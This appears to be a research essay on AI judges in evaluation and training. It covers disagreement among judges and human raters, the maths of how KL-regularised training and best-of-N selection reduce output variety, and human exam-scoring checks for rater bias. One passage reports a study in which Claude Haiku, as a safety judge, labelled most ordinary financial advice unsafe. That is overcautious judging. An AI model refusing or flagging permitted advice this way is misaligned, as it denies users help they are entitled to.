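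A human comparison would show how much of the drop comes from these effects. For each answer, researchers could set aside one of the 25 ratings and correlate it with the average of the other 24, first on all the answers and then on each subset. They could then correlate the AI judge's score with the same averages. If the judge's correlation fell by a much larger proportion than the human one, that would be evidence of a problem particular to the judge. Comparing the average of 12 ratings with the average of the other 13 would also show how closely two groups of people agree on these answers. The main results include no such human baseline, so they don't show that AI judges handle close or divisive answers worse than a person would.

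A more basic problem with using correlation here is that a judge that recognised a set of answers as equally good would give them all the same score, and identical scores cannot correlate with anything. The RewardBench 2 test of equally correct answers avoids this problem because it measures the spread of the scores. Researchers could use Jiang and colleagues' ratings to extend the test from simple requests to advice and creative writing.

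Average ratings also can't show whether a judge has adopted one group's reading. Suppose every rater gives one story a 3, while half give another story a 1 and the rest give it a 5, so both stories average 3. A judge that scored both stories 3 would match the averages, but its score for the second story would match none of the raters' scores.

### When more than one rating is defensible

Even a single rater may think that several ratings of the same answer are defensible. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy and study what happens when a form allows only one rating.

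Suppose ten raters decide whether each of three essays should pass, and a developer uses their votes to choose between two AI judges.

| Essay | Verdicts that all ten raters find defensible | Votes when they must choose one | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pass or fail | 8 pass, 2 fail | Pass | Fail |
| Second | Pass or fail | 8 pass, 2 fail | Pass | Fail |
| Third | Fail only | 10 fail | Pass | Fail |

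Judge X matches the majority vote on two essays and Judge Y on only one, so a developer relying on the forced vote would choose X. But X made the only real mistake. None of the ten raters would accept its verdict on the third essay, while all ten would accept every one of Y's verdicts.

Guerdan and colleagues describe how votes arise with a short equation:

O = F(Eθ)

For each item, θ gives the share of raters who hold each set of defensible ratings. E describes their mistakes, such as lapses of attention. F describes how people choose one rating from their set when they have to, and O is the resulting distribution of votes. On the first essay, every rater finds both a pass and a fail defensible, and F produces eight votes for a pass and two for a fail. But the same votes could come from eight people who accept only a pass and two who accept only a fail. Guerdan and colleagues prove that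 votes alone cannot distinguish these cases unless the form has an option for every possible set, such as "either verdict is reasonable". In their simulations, one rating per item on a form with such an option was about as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

The toxicity dataset contained only forced choices, so for their test on real data the researchers had to assume what share of the raters who did not call a comment toxic would have accepted that label as reasonable. If the share was 20% or less, the usual method chose the best of the five judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 30%, Claude's decisions about which comments to remove matched the human decisions 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small, and this gap is the source of the 34% loss in performance.

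The share of raters who don't call a comment toxic but would accept that label can change which comments count as toxic. Suppose 30% of raters call a comment toxic, and the researchers remove any comment that at least half of raters think could reasonably be called toxic. If 30% of the remaining raters would also accept the label, total acceptance is 51%, so the researchers remove the comment. The study shows that making raters choose one label can hide a large error, but the size of that error in practice depends on this share, which nobody measured.

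The Thai examination would be a good place to start measuring this, and doing so would be straightforward. Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both readings legitimate because the regulation allows both. If B and C said a mark of 1 was defensible, their answers would support that view. If both thought it plainly wrong, A would look more like an outlier than a representative of a minority view.

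### Judges that disagree with one another

AI judges do not always agree. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges choose the better answer in 50,013 pairs. On average, two judges picked the same answer 74% of the time. In 11,524 of the pairs, at least a third of the judges that gave a clear verdict disagreed with the majority.

To find out why, the researchers also asked each judge to compare the answers on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity, detail and humour. They excluded two judges that mostly chose whichever answer came second. Among the rest, pairs of judges that had picked opposite winners still agreed on 85.9% of these comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, but all 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight found the first more insightful.

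Cao and colleagues conclude that judges often detect the same qualities but weigh them differently. They estimated how much each quality counted toward a judge's overall choices. The weights were similar when estimated on different halves of the data but differed considerably between judges. For instance, one Gemma model weighted following instructions more heavily than correctness, and another weighted empathy more heavily than correctness.

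The differences in weights are convincing, but the 85.9% figure probably overstates how much the judges agree about individual qualities. It includes a comparison only if both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order. When the judges had picked opposite winners, only 22% of comparisons qualified. Without the swap, agreement was 69.5%. If "no clear difference" also counts as an answer, the pattern reverses, and after a correction for chance the judges agree less about individual qualities than about the winner.

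Many of the 87 qualities also overlap. An answer with more detail will usually have more elaboration and depth, so one obvious difference between two answers can lead judges to agree on several qualities. Judges who picked opposite winners agreed much less about factual accuracy (64%) and whether the final answer was correct (66%) than about harmfulness (92%). Some of their disagreement is therefore about facts that a careful reader could check, and differences in taste wouldn't justify it.

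The judges in this study had no marking regulation or model answer, which may help explain why they disagreed more than the leading judges in the Thai study. But the tasks, models and measures of agreement also differed. Having the same judges grade the same answers with and without a detailed rubric would show whether the rubric draws them toward one reading.

Safety ratings show another kind of split. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six AI judges to decide whether each of GPT-4o-Mini's answers to two groups of requests was safe. The judges saw no reference answers. One group had 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and the other had 56 requests about violence, crime and similar topics.

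For violence and crime, α was 0.60 in English and between 0.42 and 0.61 across six languages. For decisions and advice, it was about zero in every language, even though pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 74% of the English answers. Most verdicts were "safe", so judges would often agree by chance. Two judges that each called 90% of answers safe at random would agree 82% of the time.

Much of this disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields. The other judges called most of it safe. This nearly reverses the Thai result, because here one AI judge did hold a strict minority view. Haiku was also fairly consistent when the researchers rewrote the answers in different styles. Its safety verdicts had an α of 0.65 across the versions, the highest of the six judges, compared with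 0.08 for Command-A. Some changes in verdict may be justified, though, because the rewrites included more confident and more cautious versions, and cautious financial advice may well be safer.

### Do AI judges split where people do?

Disagreement among AI judges would preserve a range of readings only if it resembled disagreement among people. Vishnubhotla and colleagues collected no human ratings, so their results can't show whether one person in six or one in two would judge financial advice as Haiku did.

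In a small human study by Cao and colleagues, seven people rated 21 cases on which the AI judges had disagreed, and pairs of people chose the same winner only 58% of the time. So people also disagreed on many of these cases. But the researchers picked cases in which the differences were easy to inspect, and 21 cases are too few to show whether people and judges divide in the same proportions. The study also included only two comparison cases, so it provides little evidence about cases where the judges were unanimous and people might not be. These cases matter most for narrowing, because a reading that no judge holds is missing from the judges' verdicts.

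A stronger test would start with a random sample of answers and collect many ratings of each from people and from AI judges. If 40% of people preferred the landlord metaphor to the river, researchers would check whether about 40% of the judges did too, and whether the proportions matched across hundreds of other pairs. They would also need to run each judge several times on the same pair, to tell whether a split came from stable differences between judges or from random choices.

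The distinction matters when combining several judges in a panel to recover a missing reading. A panel of all 26 judges in the Thai study would have included only one that applied examiner A's reading to any of the three disputed answers, and it did so for two of them.

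## How training turns a judge's preferences into less varied output

A judge's slight preference for one reading or style may have too small an effect on a single score to notice. Training can turn that preference into a large change in what a model writes, because it repeatedly gives the preferred reading or style a slightly higher reward. The objective that developers usually train on shows how large the change can become.

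### The answers a perfectly trained model would give

Developers want a model to earn high rewards without moving far from the reference model, the model from which training starts. Without some limit, the model can drift into strange text that happens to score well. For a single request, the usual objective is:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Both sums run over all possible answers y. The model in training gives answer y with probability π(y), the reference model gives it with probability π_ref(y), and r(y) is its reward. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The weight β sets how heavily this penalty counts.

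Finding the best π takes a little algebra. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums fit into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)))

The products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities yet. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* into the objective gives an identity that appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026):

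J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every model. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so J is highest when π equals π*. A perfectly trained model therefore gives each answer its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Z cancels in the ratio between two answers, a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

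*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to explain why trained models lose variety. The odds of one answer over another grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. So a judge that scored all good answers equally would neither narrow nor widen the choice among them. If the reference model wrote the river metaphor 19 times as often as the landlord, the trained model would too.

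### Typicality bias as a tie-breaker

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues put their typicality term, α log π_ref(y), into the reward. Dividing it by β and taking the exponential gives π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. The optimum already contains one factor of π_ref(y), so the exponents add:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Equally good answers have the same r_true, so the second factor cancels. Training then raises each answer's probability to the power γ and rescales the results. Suppose the reference model divides its answers among three equally good metaphors.

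| Metaphor | Reference model | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time is a river | 50% | 66% | 87% |
| Time is a weaver | 30% | 24% | 11% |
| Time is a landlord | 20% | 11% | 2% |

For γ = 2, the squares of the three shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Dividing 0.25 by 0.38 gives about 66%.

Even a tiny bias can matter, because γ depends on the ratio of α to β. If both are 0.02, γ is 2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge with that α would choose an answer 20 times as predictable as an equally good rival only 51.5% of the time. An evaluation with a few hundred comparisons would probably miss a bias this small.

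These values of γ are only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues' estimate of α is per token and can't be used here. The equation also applies only when the model that defines typical text is the reference model in the penalty. The two differ when developers start reinforcement learning from a model they have already fine-tuned, as they often do. The reward would still favour text to which the base model assigns high probability, but the exponents would no longer simply add.

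One recent method, *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the assumption because its judge is a frozen copy of the starting model. If that judge favours text it can easily predict, it favours text the reference model can easily predict too.

A bias toward unusual text would have the opposite effect. If α is −β/2, γ is 0.5 and the three shares become about 42%, 32% and 26%. So training on a judge's scores can make output more or less typical, depending on what the judge rewards.

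### Small gaps with no reason behind them

A reward gap can narrow output even if it is unrelated to typicality. If the reference model is equally likely to write two good metaphors and the judge scores one of them 0.1 higher, then with β at 0.02 the odds become exp(0.1/0.02), or about 148 to 1, in favor of the higher-scoring one. At a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the same gap gives odds of more than 10^43 to 1.

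Even an inconsistent judge can create a gap of this size. Suppose it prefers the river to the landlord 60% of the time, the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and each answer faces a random answer from the same model. Against a river, another river averages 0.5 and a landlord averages 0.4. Against a landlord, a river averages 0.6 and another landlord averages 0.5. The river leads by 0.1 in both cases, which is enough because the objective depends on the average reward.

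Some training methods also enlarge small differences between scores. GRPO, a widely used method, samples a group of answers to each request. As *Grad2Reward* describes it, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.80 and four score 0.81, the mean is 0.805 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the results are −1 and +1. The results would be the same if four answers scored 0 and four scored 1. An almost meaningless difference in scores can therefore affect training as much as the difference between a wrong answer and a right one.

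Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty protects against mode collapse, partly because they define collapse differently. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model could give, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. That is true if collapse means that an answer's probability falls to zero. GX-Chen and colleagues set a stricter standard, that all high-reward answers should have a high probability. Their standard is better for users, who would hardly notice the difference between an answer that never appears and one that appears once in 150 attempts.

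Removing the KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reward maximisation itself pushes a model towards less varied output, and that the penalty counteracts this. Under idealised learning, the log odds between two outcomes change in proportion to their difference in reward, so longer training acts much like a smaller β.

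### Merits that no criterion names

Zhang and colleagues' study of rubric-based judges describes a reward equal to the weighted share of the listed criteria that an answer meets. A merit that isn't on the list therefore adds nothing to the reward, even though checking answers against set criteria might seem to guard against arbitrary preferences.

Suppose a parent asks how to get a six-year-old to eat vegetables. The rubric gives 4 points for suggesting small, repeated servings, 3 for advising against force and 3 for suggesting that the family eat together. One answer meets all three criteria and scores 1, the maximum. Another meets the first two and then suggests growing radishes with the child, which scores 0.7. Many parents might find the second answer just as useful. But with β at 0.1, the gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 20.

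An answer that covered all three points and also mentioned radishes would earn 1, the same as an answer without them, so training would neither encourage nor discourage mentioning them. If the developer also rewarded brevity, the extra words would lower the answer's reward. A criterion such as "offers a creative idea" could help, but the judge would have to decide what counts as creative, and its other biases could affect that decision.

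Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found that missing and badly chosen criteria can make a judge less accurate. Without a rubric, GPT-4o picked the better answer in 55.6% of pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. With a rubric that a model had written from the question alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9%. On a larger set of human preferences, it fell from 67.1% to 55.2%. Missing criteria probably don't explain the whole drop, because Shen and colleagues also found criteria that overlapped or favored worse answers.

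Their remedy starts with eight sample answers, four each from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, a model splits it into finer ones. On JudgeBench, the average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20, and the accuracy of the best version rose to 73.3%, a large improvement. The longer list could still miss the radishes, because the new criteria help to separate the samples, and a merit that none of the eight shows may never get a criterion. The method also discards criteria that favour answers from a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, over answers from GPT-4o. That removes many bad criteria, but it could also remove a good one if the weaker model does better on it.

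### Picking the best of several samples

Best-of-N selection narrows what users see without changing the model. If the judge always ranks one answer first, that answer wins whenever it appears at least once among the N samples. The chance of this is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is the model's probability of writing the answer. Take the model that writes the river, weaver and landlord 50, 30 and 20% of the time, and suppose the judge ranks them in that order. With four samples, users see the river 94% of the time, the weaver 6% and the landlord 0.2%. Only the ranking matters here, so a lead of 0.001 is as good as a lead of 1.

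Selection can also make a rare answer common. If the judge ranked the landlord metaphor first, users would see it 59% of the time with four samples and 97% with sixteen, but they would still mostly see one metaphor.

A developer can undo this narrowing by turning off the selection, unless the model has been trained on the winning answers. GX-Chen and colleagues discuss methods that keep high-reward answers and train the model to imitate them. A model that learned to copy the first set of winners exactly would give the river answer 94% of the time. Another round of selection with four samples would raise that to more than 99.99%.

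### Measuring variety after each stage

The equations describe perfect training on a known reward. To see what happens to real models, researchers sample many answers after each stage of training. A common sequence starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) often comes next. It trains the model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model, but has the same optimum π*. The last stage is usually reinforcement learning, often with a program that checks whether answers are correct.

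Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. According to Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the comparison showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied, both for the same request and across requests, but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following.

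Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after every training stage. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's variety set to 100.

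| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Almost all of Think's loss of variety happened during SFT, before its training used any rewards or preference pairs. The SFT examples were about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and then imitated answers from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Instruct then lost much of this restored variety during DPO.

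The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, yet it removed little variety on average. This makes sense when a program gives every correct answer the same reward, because the scores then don't favour one correct answer over another. There were exceptions, such as on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. RL-Zero's result also came with lower accuracy, since its variants solved only 50 to 61% of those problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

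Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. The share of the drop in variety that remained was 83% for instructions with strict format rules, 57 to 64% for mathematics, and less than 10% for one of the two programming tests. This method can't separate good variety from bad in stories, because no program can check whether a story is correct.

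For stories, the effective number of distinct answers among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while the trained models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 mini. The trained stories may well be better, since base models often ramble, but a judge that favoured typical stories would widen the margin. Word counts would not have shown this loss of variety, because Think's stories used a more varied vocabulary than the base model's even as their meanings became more alike.

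Two studies of the older OLMo 2 found that variety fell at every stage. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts and fed them one after another to a separate base model. If the answers repeat one another, the earlier ones make the last one easy to predict. The score is how unpredictable the last answer is to that model, multiplied by a measure of how plausible the answers are individually, so that gibberish doesn't count as variety. The score fell after SFT, again after DPO and again after reinforcement learning.

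Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose at random with set probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They measured error as the share of choices that would have to change to match the target, so a model that always picked A would have an error of 0.30. Over five such tasks, OLMo 2's average error rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. SFT and DPO each account for a little over 40% of the increase. In a fair coin toss neither answer is better, so quality control can't explain why a model picks heads more often.

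Other studies find that variety is lost at a different stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. This result and the two versions of Olmo 3 suggest that no single stage is always responsible. A stage can only remove variety that earlier stages have left, and how much it removes depends on its data.

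*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) changes only the strength of the training signal, which none of the comparisons above does. It uses multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to put individual or group interests first. The researchers trained copies of a model toward one side or the other. With SFT, the copies chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. DPO and reinforcement learning also made the trained side more dominant, and this effect grew with longer training or a weaker KL penalty, as the equation for π* predicts. The shift carried over to answers that models wrote in their own words. Because the researchers deliberately chose a one-sided signal, the experiment shows the effect of training on such a signal, not how often AI judges produce one.

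### Human feedback or AI feedback?

These experiments can't show how much narrowing comes from AI judges in particular, because none of them changed only the source of the feedback. DPO removed 23 points of variety from Olmo 3 Instruct, whose DPO data included pairs judged by a GPT model, and 4 points from Think. This doesn't show that the GPT judgments caused the difference, because the two versions' other preference data also differed. Karouzos and colleagues think the main reason is that Think had little variety left when DPO began.

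The optimum doesn't depend on who supplied the rewards, so a steady gap of 0.1 between two good answers has the same effect whether it came from a crowd of raters or from one AI judge. Training on human preferences would probably narrow a model's output as well, since *Verbalized Sampling* estimated α from human ratings. AI feedback would narrow it more if its steady gaps were larger, or if its low cost led developers to train longer on the same preferences.

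### Causes that need no judge

Pretraining can explain why a base model favours some answers, but not why its output becomes less varied afterward. If most of the metaphors about time in a model's training text involve rivers, its output will be repetitive before anyone has scored an answer. The base models that Jang and colleagues tested were already poor at random choice, with average errors of about 0.2, but more pretraining didn't make them worse. Qwen2.5-Coder and an instruction-tuned model both started from the same base model. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was pretrained on a huge amount of additional text, had an error of 0.17, while the instruction-tuned model reached 0.54.

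Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stronger alternative to AI judges as an explanation for less varied output. Jang and colleagues found that a Mistral model's error rose from 0.20 to 0.45, although its developers describe using SFT and don't mention reinforcement learning from human feedback. AI judges could still contribute to a loss of variety during SFT, because developers also use them to choose fine-tuning examples.

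Chat templates, the fixed text that marks where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins, may also contribute. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yun and colleagues that links rigid templates to less varied output. The template could have affected the first drop in Khoriaty and colleagues' study, where the base model received its prompts as raw text. But templates can't be the whole explanation, because the error also rose when Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and gradually added the changes that SFT had made to OLMo 2's weights. It went from 0.236 with none of the change to 0.317 with all of it, and reached 0.410 when they scaled the full change up by a quarter.

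Synthetic data can spread one model's habits to others. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories from 20 language models and found that two characters drawn at random shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average when the researchers did nothing to prevent it. They cite work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one cliché, a character named Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's training data. This is unusually direct evidence for a cause other than reward. It doesn't explain why those stories contained the cliché, and a judge could have helped select them.

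Fine-tuning can also leave a model's output too varied. Skobelev and colleagues measured the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. For the three metaphors, this chance is 38% under the reference model, 50% at γ = 2 and 76% at γ = 4. The researchers divided a model's chance of a match by the chance for the people it should resemble, so a ratio above 1 means too little variety and one below 1 means too much.

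A ratio below 1 can arise when a model has seen too few examples. Suppose 90% of people give one answer and 10% give another, while the model starts at 50–50 and reaches only 70–30 by the end of training. Two of the model's answers match 58% of the time, while two people's answers match 82% of the time, so the ratio is 0.71. Skobelev and colleagues found errors in both directions in experiments with small models and artificial languages.

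They then fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on human data. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the researchers compared the structure of solutions instead of looking for exact matches, the starting ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. With enough human examples, the ratios moved toward 1 from both sides. SFT therefore pulls a model toward the variety in its examples and doesn't inherently narrow output. This would explain why examples from two teacher models left Olmo 3 Think with so little variety.

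## How human scoring programmes find and correct rater bias

Training can magnify a judge's small preferences, so it helps to find them before training starts. Examination bodies have long had to do the same with human raters. A big writing test can employ more than a thousand raters, and a student can lose marks just because a harsh one scored the essay. In the United States, the main professional guidance is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, produced jointly by three associations, including the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME, *Testing Standards*). Under the Standards, testing programmes should monitor human scoring and correct systematic errors (Palermo, 2022, *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*).

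### Preparing the rubric and the raters

The American testing organisation ETS, in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), describes the usual steps and illustrates them with two case studies. One covers a test whose essays are scored from 1 to 5. While developing the rubric, staff had raters think aloud and interviewed them about how they reached their decisions. A committee of writing experts then approved the rubric. An essay earns a 3 if it is "obviously flawed but demonstrates competence in conveying meaning", and two careful readers could easily disagree about which essays fit that description.

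Experts illustrate the description of each score with real answers and agree on a score for each answer. ETS advises them to include a variety of approaches and styles at every score, along with some answers that are unusual or hard to score. Raters learn from these samples what a good answer looks like, so if every sample with a 5 presented both sides of an argument, a rater might mark down an equally good essay that told a story.

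But ETS also wants every sample to have a clear consensus score, because an unclear one could teach raters to make mistakes. In the essay test, staff reviewed any sample that fewer than 60% of raters had scored exactly as the experts did. They replaced samples whose agreed score turned out to be wrong, and used some borderline ones for teaching instead of testing. This is a fair way to test raters, but it means they are seldom tested on cases where the rubric doesn't settle the score.

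According to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response/Open-Response Questions and Essays*, raters next answer the test question themselves, discuss the rubric and the samples, and score a practice set. Then they score a qualifying set, with two chances to pass.

Palermo studied a programme that tested about 1.7 million students in English in 2017, using short written answers scored from 0 to 2. To qualify, a rater had to give the expert score to at least 7 of the 10 answers in one of two sets. A rater who was off by two points on any answer failed that set. Tests this short let many weak raters through. Ignoring the two-point rule, a rater who would match the experts on only 60% of answers in the long run has a 38% chance of getting 7 or more right in one set, and a 62% chance of doing so in at least one of two.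 Even so, raters who did better on the qualifying sets were more accurate afterwards, while experience and education did not predict accuracy.

### Checking scores during marking

Once scoring begins, supervisors slip answers that experts have already scored into each rater's queue and compare the rater's scores with the experts'. They also re-read some of the answers the rater has just scored, which ETS calls backrating. The table shows the settings in the two ETS case studies. The second case study covers a social studies test, in which people scored answers only once, during a trial of new questions.

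| Check | Essays (scores 1–5) | Short answers (0–1 or 0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-scored answers in the queue | About 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |
| Raters per supervisor | 12 | 6 |
| Agreement with pre-scored answers that avoids an investigation | 0.78–0.85 | 0.80 or more |
| Agreement between raters that avoids an investigation | 0.73–0.83 | 0.75 or more |

The agreement figures are quadratic weighted kappas, which can be read like the α from the Thai examination because both use squared differences. A two-point disagreement therefore counts four times as much as a one-point one. The acceptable ranges for the essays came from the previous two years, so an unusually high figure would also prompt an investigation.

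A threshold doesn't guarantee good agreement between raters. In the short-answer case study, agreement was 0.85 on two questions but only 0.53 to 0.59 on the other three. After an investigation, staff may retrain raters, clarify the scoring notes or rescore answers. They may also add sample answers that show an approach students have only recently begun to use, which can widen what raters recognise as good.

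Palermo's data show that some of these problems are hard to fix by retraining raters or replacing one qualified rater with another, because the difficulty often lies in particular answers. The programme's 1,329 raters gave 644,670 scores to pre-scored answers, with an average error of 0.15 points, equivalent to a one-point error on roughly one answer in seven. Accuracy varied relatively little between raters or between teams but considerably between answers, and measurable features of the text explained part of the variation between answers.

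### When two scores differ

Massachusetts has two people score every high school essay. In the programme Palermo studied, two raters independently scored only 15% of answers, mainly to monitor consistency. When an answer has two scores, the programme needs a rule for combining them.

In the ETS essay test, a person and an automated scoring engine both score the essay. If their scores differ by more than one point, a second person scores it too, and the final score is the average of all three. For example, if the first reader gives a 5, the engine a 2 and the second reader a 3, the essay gets 3.33. Discarding the 5 as an outlier would give it 2.5. ETS reports that averaging all three produced the most accurate scores in this programme. The first reader's score still counts under this rule, though a sharp disagreement results in a middling score.

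Published agreement rates can make such disagreements look rarer than they are, because some count scores one point apart as agreement. On a question in one subject of MTEL, the Massachusetts licensing tests for teachers, the agreement rate was 98.7%. The two scorers gave identical scores in 67.4% of cases and scores one point apart in another 31.3%. Two people choosing scores at random on a four-point scale would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time.

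Two harsh raters will agree closely with each other, and the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* warns that even exact agreement cannot show what kind of error raters are making.

### What each rater effect looks like in the scores

*Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (Myford and Wolfe, 2003) describes how to detect five rater effects. Three of them show up when a rater scores a set of essays on a single scale. Suppose experts agree that five essays deserve scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and three raters score the same essays.

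| Scores from | Scores for the five essays | Average | Standard deviation | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 1.41 | |
| Severe rater | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.2 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Rater with central tendency | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Erratic rater | 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 | 3.0 | 1.41 | 0.50 |

A severe rater lowers the average score but hardly affects the correlation, so a programme that checked only correlations would miss the severity. Central tendency does not change the average but narrows the spread of scores, so weak essays score too high and strong ones too low. Eckes and Jin (2021) study this effect and its opposite, extremity, in which a rater overuses the ends of the scale. An erratic rater's scores have a normal average and spread but go to the wrong essays.

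The fourth effect, halo, can appear only when the same piece of work gets at least two separate scores. Massachusetts grades tenth-grade essays from 1 to 5 for the development of ideas and from 1 to 3 for standard English. An essay with excellent ideas and poor spelling might deserve a 5 and a 1, but a rater impressed by the ideas might give it a 5 and a 3. Across many essays, the two scores would rise and fall together more than they should.

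Good writers tend to be good at several things, so correlated scores can reflect a real link between skills as well as halo, as Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) stress in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*. This makes it difficult to tell how much of the correlation is due to halo. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, therefore looks for halo in what remains after a statistical model has accounted for the quality of each essay. A good first answer can also improve a rater's opinion of the same student's second answer, so ETS limits how many answers from one student go to the same rater.

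Differential severity, the last effect on Myford and Wolfe's list, means being harsher toward some people or kinds of work than toward others. Typicality bias would be an effect of this kind, because a rater could score ordinary essays fairly and still mark down good unusual ones. Programmes usually check for differences between groups of people. In a study of TestDaF, a German-language examination, Eckes found no gender bias in the raters as a group, but they were much less consistent in applying the scoring criteria than in ranking examinees. To check for typicality bias, someone would first have to label the essays as typical or unusual.

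Drift is a change in a rater's standards over time. To detect it in the essay test, ETS mixed 2,000 essays from the previous three years into the current queue, without telling the raters which were old. Staff investigated whenever the new average for essays with the same original score differed from that score by more than 0.25. For example, they would investigate if essays that first received a 2 now averaged below 1.75 or above 2.25.

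This check works best in the middle of the scale. Essays that originally received a 1 can't score any lower, so ordinary inconsistency will raise their new average even if standards haven't changed. It will likewise lower the average of essays that received a 5. A small shift at either end is therefore weaker evidence of drift than the same shift at 3.

### Separating the rater from the work

Finding a severe rater is easier than correcting the scores, because a low average could also mean that the rater received weak essays. The many-facet Rasch model estimates both explanations at once. The model, which Linacre published in 1989, says that the log-odds of a piece of work getting score k instead of k − 1 are:

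log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − λ − δ − τ_k

θ is the quality of the work, λ is the severity of the rater and δ is the difficulty of the criterion. The step threshold, τ_k, is how much harder it is to reach score k from the score just below. If the choice is between those two scores, the probability of the higher one follows the same logistic curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula, with θ − λ − δ − τ_k in place of the difference in rewards.

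Suppose an essay has a quality of 1.0, and the criterion difficulty and step threshold are both zero. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, quality minus severity is 1.5, so the probability of giving the higher score is 0.82. For a rater with a severity of 1.0, the difference is zero and the probability is 0.50.

The programme can correct a score by estimating what a rater of average severity would have given the essay. The average of the two raters' severities, −0.5 and 1.0, is 0.25, which gives a probability of 0.68 for either rater's essays. Bannò and colleagues use a version of this calculation and call the result a fair average score.

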